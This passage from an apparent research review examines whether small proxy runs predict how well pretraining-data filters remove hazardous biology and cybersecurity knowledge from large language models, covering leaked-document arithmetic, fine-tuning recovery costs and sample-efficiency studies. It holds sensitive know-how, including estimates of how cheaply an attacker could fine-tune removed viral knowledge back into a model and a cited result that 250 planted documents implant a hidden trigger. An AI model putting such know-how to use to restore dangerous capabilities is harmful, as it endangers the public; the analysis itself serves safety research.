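The smallest models recovered quickly partly because they had lost so little. The number of tokens needed for recovery also rose, from about 0.1 per cent of the pretraining total at 150 million parameters to between 0.25 and 0.42 per cent at 3 billion. But even at 3 billion parameters, recovery would cost only about $47 to $79 in rented computing, assuming that the attacker already has the viral sequences.

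Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Their larger models needed less fine-tuning as a percentage of pretraining. The two findings may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford used about 30 times as many for their largest model as for their smallest. If the fine-tuning needed had grown tenfold over that range, its share of pretraining would still have fallen by two thirds. The absolute amount of fine-tuning is the better measure of protection, because it determines how much work an attacker has to do.

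Filtering did become more durable relative to unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose a capability. Rathi and Radford used an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on text from the domain to be forgotten. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo RMU, as a share of pretraining, fell faster than the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, reversing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing RMU. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, so a filter's durability depends heavily on how much it lets through.

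Roland and colleagues also report that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but their test became weaker as the models grew. They fine-tuned every model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain. This equalled about a fifth of the baseline's training text on the subject for the 50-million-parameter model, but about 0.2 per cent for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker can collect more text to restore a larger model's knowledge, so the result does not show how the effort needed for full recovery changes with model size.

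Fine-tuning on permitted data can also recover part of the capability that a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model, which had not yet been fine-tuned. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, and it stayed ahead. A filtered model's score just after pretraining can therefore understate what it will be able to do after fine-tuning for a particular task.

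## The view that small runs overstate a filter's effect

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters, often with filters that missed very little. Some researchers suspect that the trend reverses in much larger models, because these train on more of the text that a filter misses and learn more from it. The argument has four premises:

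1. Every filter lets some hazardous documents through.
2. A larger training corpus contains more of these leaked documents.
3. A larger model needs no more exposures to a fact than a small one does to learn it, and perhaps fewer.
4. The facts it learns this way add up to a usable capability.

If all four hold, a filter that keeps a 1-billion-parameter model from learning hazardous material could fail on a frontier model, and the proxy run would not reveal this in advance.

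### How firmly researchers hold this view

As a caution about their own results, Rathi and Radford suggest that a filter's benefit could grow with model size and then shrink, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. A very capable model might work out a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter. It might also learn the skill from examples in its prompt, such as ones found by a search tool, which even a filter with perfect recall would not prevent. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

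They would still want to filter even if the benefit shrank. A model that barely knew a subject would have to reason through it at length, which would give a monitor more text in which to spot misuse. This only helps when the developer runs the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the monitor off.

Casper and colleagues are more neutral, calling it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make the argument most firmly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They write that because larger models learn more from each example, even small amounts of mislabelled text "could give rise to dangerous capabilities". They give this as a reason to use another method, which confines what a model learns from hazardous text to one part of the network and then deletes that part. Their own largest model had 254 million parameters, so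 the paper assumes this risk in large models and does not demonstrate it.

### How much a filter misses

No known filter catches all the hazardous text in web data, so the first premise is safe to accept. The amount that gets through is much less certain, and published recall figures may understate it.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that the test set behind their blocklist's 98 per cent recall came almost entirely from scientific papers, whereas the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To widen the set, they had a language model rewrite papers in those styles. They also added web pages that another language model had labelled, but they chose these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could hardly miss any. Adding the 1,027 hazardous web pages to the 9,782 other hazardous documents raised measured recall from 98.02 to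 98.21 per cent, the rise expected if the blocklist caught all 1,027. The figure therefore doesn't account for hazardous web pages that contain too few blocklist terms to be flagged.

A filter built from English papers could also miss most of the hazardous text in other languages in a frontier corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained on English text, but the internet is multilingual, which Casper and colleagues list among the reasons filtering is hard to scale up.

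### How the number of leaked documents grows

If hazardous text makes up the same share of every corpus, then

leaked documents = training tokens × hazardous share × (1 − recall) / tokens per document.

Suppose that 0.01 per cent of training tokens are hazardous, that a filter catches 95 per cent of them, and that each hazardous document has 1,680 tokens, the average length of the documents planted in training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In a proxy run on 10 billion tokens, the filter misses 50,000 hazardous tokens, or about 30 documents. In a target run on 10 trillion tokens, it misses 50 million, or about 30,000 documents.

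Leaked documents make up 0.0005 per cent of all tokens in both runs, but the target run has a thousand times as many of them. To keep that number to 30, the developer would need a recall of 99.995 per cent. Few classifiers could reach that recall without also discarding a lot of harmless scientific text.

If the world holds only a limited stock of hazardous documents, the number that a filter misses stops growing once the corpus contains them all. Suppose there are 20,000 and the filter has 95 per cent recall, so it misses 1,000. If the 10-trillion-token target corpus contains the whole stock, a proxy corpus made from a random thousandth of it contains about one missed document, and the count still grows a thousandfold between proxy and target. But a proxy corpus with many specialist papers might already contain most of the stock, in which case its count would be close to the target's.

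Deduplication also slows the growth. Suppose that the 30,000 leaked documents in the target corpus are ten copies each of 3,000 texts. Removing the copies leaves 3,000 documents. The 30 leaked documents in a small random sample are nearly all different, so deduplicating the sample removes almost nothing, and the count grows only a hundredfold, from 30 to 3,000. (A developer who deduplicates the full corpus before drawing the sample avoids this mismatch, because the sample then has the same leak rate as the target.)

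Developers do deduplicate their training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a deduplicated corpus of about 410 million documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorisation, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. But deduplication only removes copies, so ten pages that explain the same technique in different words all stay in the corpus.

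### When the gap would stop widening

A count of 30,000 documents sounds alarming, but they may be spread thinly over a large subject. Suppose that the subject consists of 10,000 facts, that each hazardous document states one of them at random, and that a model learns a fact once it has trained on three documents that state it. If the corpus contains *m* such documents per fact on average, the share of facts the model learns is about

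1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

The table applies this to the example above, assuming new hazardous documents arrive at a constant rate. The number of facts and the learning rule are invented, and the calculation does not include model size.

| Training tokens | Leaked documents | Facts learned without a filter | Facts learned with the filter | Filtering gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
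| 100 billion | 300 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 1 trillion | 3,000 | 94% | 0.4% | 93 points |
| 10 trillion | 30,000 | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| 30 trillion | 90,000 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

The gap widens and then closes, as in Rathi and Radford's conjecture. A developer who stopped at 1 trillion tokens would conclude that the filter worked almost perfectly and was improving with scale. Small runs can therefore both understate and overstate the effect of the same filter, over different ranges.

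The turning point depends heavily on how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. If one document per fact were enough, the filtered model would know 95 per cent of the facts after 10 trillion tokens. If it needed ten documents per fact, it would know only 0.1 per cent at that point but 41 per cent after 30 trillion tokens, which is close to what the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on. If larger models learn from fewer exposures, the turning point would come earlier.

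A filter's effect at scale also depends on whether its misses are random. A classifier gives similar texts similar scores, so its misses probably cluster by language, style or subtopic. In the extreme case, a filter might miss every document about 5 per cent of the facts and catch every document about the rest. The filtered model would then learn only that 5 per cent, however large the corpus became, and would never catch up with an unfiltered model. A developer whose filter has 95 per cent recall therefore needs to know which documents it misses.

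The gap closes in the table only because the unfiltered model runs out of facts to learn. A real subject has many rare facts, which an unfiltered model would keep learning as it trained on more text. The gap might then stay wide even as the filtered model's remaining capability grew.

### What leaks do to the compute slowdown

In the table, the filtered model always scores the same as an unfiltered model trained on a twentieth of the text, because both were trained on the same number of hazardous documents. By this measure, the filter's effect is constant, even where the gap in percentage points has almost closed.

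This puts a ceiling on the compute slowdown in compute-optimal training. An unfiltered model with a twentieth of the parameters and a twentieth of the tokens uses 1/400 of the compute and sees the same amount of hazardous text. The filtered model is larger and has trained on more text about everything else, so it should do at least as well on the forget domain. The slowdown can then be no more than

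1 / (1 − recall)² = 1 / 0.05² = 400.

The ceiling assumes that the filter misses a random sample of the hazardous text and that the extra harmless text does not dilute what the model learns from that sample. Under these assumptions, a constant leak rate makes the slowdown level off, not fall. It would fall only if larger models also learned more from the same number of hazardous documents. A U-shaped slowdown therefore requires a stronger version of the third premise than growth in remaining capability does.

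Glarou and Jaggi's results are only weak evidence that a document filter's effect levels off as models grow. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions with no clear trend across model sizes, by 1.39 at 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at 1.03 billion. With token filtering at the same filtering rate, the increase grew from 2.39 at 113 million parameters to 2.61 at 521 million. A document filter's effect should level off earlier because it leaves medical sentences in the pages it keeps. However, each size had only one pretraining run per method, and a constant difference in loss can also mean a growing slowdown.

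### Whether a proxy run should copy the rate or the count

A developer who applies the real filter to a random sample of the real corpus reproduces the frontier run's leak rate in the small run. This is the right test if what a model learns depends on the hazardous share of its training text. If learning depends instead on how many times the model sees hazardous text, the small run needs as many leaked documents as the frontier run.

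Published results point both ways. Souly and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed while model and corpus grew, and 250 were enough to implant a hidden trigger at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, provides evidence that models remember a piece of inserted text less well when the corpus around it is larger. Souly and colleagues' documents all taught one simple response, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so they are a poor guide to how a model learns a subject from scattered facts. (The section on whether larger models learn rare facts from fewer documents weighs this evidence.)

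Roland and colleagues' scaling runs test neither a constant leak rate nor a constant leak count, because their filter leaked almost nothing.

Copying all 30,000 of the target's leaked documents into a 10-billion-token proxy run would make them 0.5 per cent of its data, 50 times the share of hazardous text in the corpus before filtering. The "filtered" proxy would then contain far more hazardous text than a normal unfiltered one.

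A less demanding method is to match the target run's number of leaked documents per fact, but only for a small sample of facts. In the example, that number is about three, so a developer could pick 100 harmless but obscure facts, plant three documents on each, and test whether the proxy learns them. These 300 documents would make up only 0.005 per cent of a 10-billion-token run. They should state each fact in different words, as leaked documents would. Planting copies would measure the effect of repetition, which deduplication largely removes from real corpora.

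Even this test can overstate or understate the filter's effect. The planted documents make up a larger share of a small corpus, which may make them easier to learn, but a small model may be worse at learning from a few examples. Training the proxy once with the target's leak rate and once with its number of documents per fact would show how much the result depends on that choice. If the proxy fails to learn the facts in both runs, a larger model might still learn them from the same documents.

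### What the learning premises need

The third premise requires only that larger models need no more documents to learn from than small models do, since the number of leaked documents is growing anyway. Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning results are consistent with this. Their document-filtered models matched the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical papers after about 130,000 tokens of medical text at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1.03 billion, or roughly 60 to 80 documents of the length used above. However, those tokens came all at once, after pretraining, whereas leaked documents are scattered throughout training, and a model may forget one before it is trained on the next. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how medical papers are written.

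Much of the text that gets past a filter may be fragments that the classifier could not recognise, but Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models extract useful information even from very noisy text.

The fourth premise needs the most support. Suppose a task requires ten facts and the filtered model has learned each with the probability in the table. The chance that it knows all ten is only 0.4 per cent (0.58¹⁰) after 10 trillion tokens, but about 94 per cent after 30 trillion. Capability therefore lags behind knowledge and then rises suddenly, so a developer who tracked only success at the whole task would see almost no success until shortly before the filter failed. Tests of single facts would give an earlier warning.

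Real models may do better than this calculation suggests, because they can infer some missing facts and users can supply others. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, and they ask whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from text that a filter had rightly judged harmless. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short French passages in those documents. But a few common phrases are much easier to assemble than a laboratory protocol, in which one wrong step can ruin the result. Text that a filter misses also cannot teach a model practical skills that nobody has written down.

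## The view that small runs measure the wrong thing

Documents that the filter misses matter only if a model needs text on a dangerous subject to help with it. A frontier model might not need such text, because it could work out the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that the filter left in, or search the web for it. In that case, a small model's ignorance after filtering would be weak evidence of what a large model could do.

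This view combines three claims that need separate evidence: a capable model can infer the missing knowledge, it can look that knowledge up, and small models cannot show either ability.

### How inference and search would shrink the gap

Suppose that a task depends on many separate facts. For each fact, let *m* be the chance that the model remembers it, *i* the chance that it can infer it and *s* the chance that it can find it by searching. If these are independent,

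chance of having the fact = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *s*).

A hazard filter lowers only *m*, so the filtering gap is the drop in *m* multiplied by (1 − *i*)(1 − *s*). The gap shrinks as the model gets better at inference or search. In the invented example below, filtering lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.1, *i* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.8.

| What the model can use | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
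| Memory | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Memory and inference | 93% | 37% | 56 points |
| Memory, inference and search | 99% | 87% | 11 points |

Testing a small model's knowledge estimates the first row, but the danger to the public depends on the last row. Assuming independence probably understates the last gap, because facts that are hard to find are often hard to infer too.

This problem affects rankings of filters less. If *i* and *s* are the same for the facts that two filters remove, both gaps shrink by the same factor and the better filter still ranks higher. The order can change if one filter removes many facts that a model could reconstruct from any textbook, while the other removes fewer facts that are hard to recover.

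### Anthropic's judgement on filtering for weapons

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that effective filtering, unlike most safeguards, would still protect against someone who jailbreaks a model or steals its weights. But removing only the text directly about these weapons had "relatively small effects" on what models could do in these domains. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

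Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data as well" but did not get enough assurance from it. The post doesn't specify which data this was. The company prefers Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, because it can update them easily when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering data on subjects with few legitimate uses.

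The post gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether it refers to the experiment by Chen and colleagues or to later work. Chen and colleagues give a more positive account, but it is compatible with Wei's. The 33 per cent reduction they report was a fall of only 2.9 points, which Wei could fairly call small. They also found that an over-aggressive filter mainly harmed performance on harmless chemistry and biology, which is the cost Wei describes. At the threshold they chose, however, scores on those subjects did not fall significantly.

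### Kyle O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the statement but argued that it left out details others would need to assess it. Wei had not said how carefully Anthropic built its filters, how much knowledge of neighbouring subjects the models lost compared with an unfiltered baseline, or whether the tests were textbook questions or longer tasks designed by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. If Anthropic extrapolated from small models, its case against filtering also depends on proxy runs.

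The choice of replacement text could explain some of the disagreement. O'Brien reported that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the harm to benign knowledge. An experiment that replaced them with random web pages would overstate how much filtering has to harm that knowledge.

O'Brien accepted that people could reasonably debate the case of closed models, because their developers can add safeguards after training and screen every conversation. No such safeguard has yet lasted in an open-weight model, so even a filter with a modest effect may be worth using there.

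### Filtering in released models

No frontier developer is known to have published results for two full-scale models that differ only in whether their pretraining data went through a hazard filter. One researcher told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their data but are so secretive about pretraining that outsiders cannot know whether they do.

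Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model had reached AI Safety Level 3. For weapons, this is the level at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The card's section on weapons does not mention a pretraining filter. Someone responding to Wei's post asserted that Anthropic had filtered some weapons information from Opus 4's training data to keep the model below this level. If so, the filter did not make Anthropic confident that the model was below it.

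Anthropic's documents on later models describe other methods. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic refers only to general "data cleaning and filtering methods", such as deduplication. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 is available to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement. The added safeguards, rather than a lack of knowledge, therefore keep Fable from doing these tasks.

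OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the model card, it reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information that it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this cut. The two performed similarly on general benchmarks, so a successful filter should have made gpt-oss-120b worse than o4-mini on biology, but it did not.

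This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. The two models were not a controlled pair, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had gone through the GPT-4o filters too. If it had, the comparison tested only the halving of the biology data. Halving a subject's text is like using a filter with 50 per cent recall, for which the ceiling derived in the previous section allows a compute slowdown of at most

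1 / (1 − 0.5)² = 4.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, about ten months of growth would offset a fourfold slowdown. Other differences between two models could easily hide an effect of that size.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "High" level of biological capability, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. But OpenAI's o3, which scored higher on most of the same biology tests, was also below that level, so this result does not show that the filter worked.

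### A frontier model with cybersecurity data removed

The closest thing to a controlled comparison at frontier scale concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training but kept general coding tasks. The model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with that data. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

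The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19.0 per cent, but the model remained very capable. In each task, the model had three attempts to take control of real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It had the source code and a short hint. Because it could study the program and test its ideas, it needed to remember less than it would for a closed-book question.

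According to Maier, however, Moonshot removed the data from two stages after the original pretraining: mid-training, which continues pretraining on more selective data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. A hazard filter applied before pretraining, which Moonshot didn't test here, might have had a larger effect. The 81 per cent therefore doesn't show that a model can infer hacking skills from ordinary code alone.

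### Inferring what the filter removed

The general argument that a model could infer filtered information is that people worked out every existing dangerous technology without instructions, so a sufficiently capable model could do so again from the same science. But those people also ran experiments, because reasoning can narrow the options for a laboratory procedure but often only a trial will show which one works. Facts that follow from general principles should therefore be easier for a model to infer than details found by trial and error.

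The clearest direct evidence that inference improves with scale comes from Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models, whose predictions for viral proteins improved with size. But that experiment did not involve reasoning in words, the ability that most clearly separates frontier models from proxies.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest that broad biological skill and specific weapons knowledge do not always improve together. Without search tools, the model matched or exceeded human performance on questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, and it outscored earlier Claude models on them. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, compared with 18 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a model could easily infer weapons knowledge from general biology, Opus 4's score on the weapons questions should have risen too. But 33 questions are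 too few to detect a modest improvement, and Anthropic considers the grading unreliable.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss more computation at answer time by having it answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. This did not improve its scores on practical biological knowledge or troubleshooting. The result does not rule out that a model could infer the answers by reasoning for longer, since a majority vote helps only when the model already tends towards the right answer.

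OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, using protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Even with this training and a web browser, the model did worse than human experts. OpenAI had added this training data after the evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed its methods and recommended training data more like the test. In mid-2025, then, neither reasoning nor search had made up for a laboratory scientist's practical experience. This result may no longer hold, because models have improved since, and Anthropic reports better "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning" in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

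### Looking it up

The evidence that models can look up missing knowledge is stronger. Even the 7-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous text placed in their prompts, and a frontier model can also find such text itself. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's earlier work found that web browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. Anthropic found that models could score very highly on several computational biology tasks by searching the literature or remembering it, although the tasks were meant to test reasoning and the use of specialist software.

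People can search the web themselves, so a model that only repeats what it finds there adds little. Anthropic ran a trial to measure what a model adds. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources and scored 25 per cent on average. People who could also use Claude Opus 4 and its research tools, without the model's safeguards, scored 63 per cent, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent. Every plan still contained errors serious enough to make it fail.

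The trial shows that a model can help people who already have internet access, but not how much of the help came from facts Claude had memorized and how much from its ability to find and combine sources. Measuring that would require a comparison with a filtered version of the same model. If most of the help came from finding and combining sources, filtering would have prevented little of it.

O'Brien has come to take this problem more seriously. While writing *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien argued that people who can search for hazardous text gain little from a model that reads it for them. In an autumn 2026 post, O'Brien called this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. O'Brien can program, yet gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien also worried in the post that the paper had been too optimistic about filtering, and argued that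 even aggressive filtering would not remain effective as models improve.

Even with a perfect filter, the developer of a closed model that can search needs another safeguard to stop it from looking up dangerous information. If that safeguard were reliable, it would also work on a model that already had the knowledge, and the filter would be unnecessary. The case for filtering a closed model therefore depends on the other safeguard sometimes failing. When it does, an attacker still has to make the filtered model find the information, which takes more steps and gives the developer more chances to notice.

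### What a small model can show

The claim that small models cannot reveal inference or search is only partly right. The protein experiment detected a simple kind of inference in models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and *Deep Ignorance* detected the use of supplied text at 7 billion. Small models cannot yet show whether a model will plan a long search, judge conflicting sources and fill the remaining gaps by reasoning. This is partly because of their size and partly because proxy runs usually stop after pretraining, whereas developers teach reasoning and tool use mostly through later reinforcement learning.

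The usual measurements add to the problem. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the modular method that Roland and colleagues compared with filtering, acknowledges that its experiments measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. It adds that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Low loss on biology papers and high loss on virology papers would not rule out such entanglement, because a model may predict virology text badly and still be able to reason about viruses.

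A developer could get around part of this limitation by measuring memory, inference and search in different models. The developer could use proxy runs to estimate how much a filter lowers *m*, and estimate *i* and *s* by asking an existing frontier model about harmless scientific findings published after its training data ended. The model's score without search would show how often it can infer a finding it has never read, and its score with search would show how often it can find one. These questions would probably overstate inference, because a model that has missed one recent finding still knows the field around it, while a good hazard filter removes much of that field too.

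## Whether larger models learn rare facts from fewer documents

Hazardous documents that a filter misses do harm only if the model learns from them. The argument that small runs overstate a filter's effect assumes that a large model needs no more documents to learn a fact than a small one does. Researchers have tested this assumption with harmless facts, such as birthplaces and the titles of scholarly papers, and found that model size matters a great deal. They have seldom tested facts as rare as hazardous facts would be after good filtering.

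A model is sample-efficient if it learns a lot from few examples. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured this by training eight models on the same Wikipedia text. For each fact, such as which company makes an aircraft, they counted the sentences that mention both the aircraft and the company. They then fitted a curve to the models' answers on a multiple-choice test:

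chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α,

where *x* is the number of sentences and α is higher for a more sample-efficient model. For models based on the Llama design, α was 0.103 at 208 million parameters and 0.120 at 360 million. By this formula, the smaller model needs about 240 sentences for an even chance of answering correctly, and the larger one about 110.

The larger models' advantage came from rare facts. In each of four designs, the larger model beat the smaller one by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences. On more common facts, two of the four larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

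Christoph and colleagues kept the corpus fixed, but a target run has both a larger model and a larger corpus than its proxy. A developer therefore needs to know how learning depends on model size, the number of documents that state a fact, and the share of the corpus those documents make up.

### Early work on long-tail knowledge

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted a training document as relevant to a trivia question if it mentioned both the question's main subject and the answer. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. Only a third of the relevant documents that the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may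 include only three or four useful ones.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had not learned those answers either. The second run was in effect a test of a filter with very high recall, and the filter appeared to make almost no difference for rare facts.

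On questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending this trend suggested that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match human performance. That forecast is a poor guide to current models because it held the training text fixed. At the time, developers trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. They now train on tens of trillions, so a fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus may have many more in a current one.

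### Rare facts in current models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in a public catalogue, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

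One topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas, had only 32 works. For this topic, the formula gives a score of 0.04 at 7 billion parameters and 0.56 at 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43. A developer who judged from the 7B model would have expected almost no knowledge of the topic at any size.

It is harder to say how much rarer a fact the larger model can learn. The formula equates a tenfold increase in parameters with a 1,650-fold increase in *S*, which greatly overstates the gain in sample efficiency because further papers on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. A paper's citation count may better indicate how often the training data mentions it. Among the papers that models recalled correctly, the median number of citations fell by a factor of only about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Both figures come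 from observing finished models, and the larger ones may also have had better training data.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 38 points between 7 billion and 1.6 trillion. Part of this trend is built into the test, because Li graded the questions by which of six reference models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

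Li also found that newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used on each token. Comparing a proxy with a frontier model by compute may therefore understate the gap in their factual knowledge.

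### Biographies mixed with web text

None of these studies of finished models controlled how often each fact appeared. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by inventing people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could not infer these facts. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were in a new order, and each sentence used one of five templates. The researchers mixed the biographies with educational web text and trained models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the design of Pythia, an open model family built for research. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the exact answer when completing a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

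The main test of model size used 320,000 biographies and models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens. Biographies made up 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the text. At each share, models below a critical size recalled almost nothing, while recall in models above it soon exceeded 60 per cent. The critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the text.

The share had a similar threshold at a fixed model size. The table gives results for 70-million-parameter models, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 0.4 per cent.

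| Biographies' share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Training for longer did not help much below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, the model still recalled almost nothing after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had a similar threshold in the share, but Gu and colleagues trained these on far fewer biographies and did not use them to measure the critical model size.

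### Why a small model ignores facts it has room for

The small models did not simply run out of space. Researchers measure knowledge capacity in bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports earlier findings of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. If a dangerous subject consisted of 10,000 facts of 50 bits each, then at 1 bit per parameter it would fill only 0.5% of the capacity of a 100-million-parameter model.

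Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who fills the limited space with whatever is worth most per unit of volume. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so the model uses its capacity where doing so lowers that average most. Whether it learns a rare fact therefore depends on what else it could learn from the web.

Suppose that the lowest loss a model with capacity *M* can reach on web text is *C* + *A* × *M*^(−α), where *C*, *A* and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers the loss by about α*A* × *M*^(−(α+1)), which shrinks as the model grows. Using that unit to store a fact lowers the loss in proportion to *f*, the fact's frequency in the training text. The model learns the fact when storing it is worth more, so the critical frequency is

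*f* ∝ *M*^(−(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues measured α at 0.283 on web text. At that value, a model ten times larger gains about one nineteenth as much from its next unit of capacity. If the small model gains 10 by using that unit on web text, the large model gains about 0.5. For a fact that yields 2 per unit of capacity in either model, the large model therefore gains more by learning the fact, while the small model gains more by using the capacity on web text.

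To test the power law, the researchers filled 1 per cent of the training text with 10,000 biographies, which appeared at widely varying frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80 per cent. The measured exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. The pattern was similar in released models, where larger ones could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects, though the slope differed between model families.

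### What a threshold would mean for a proxy run

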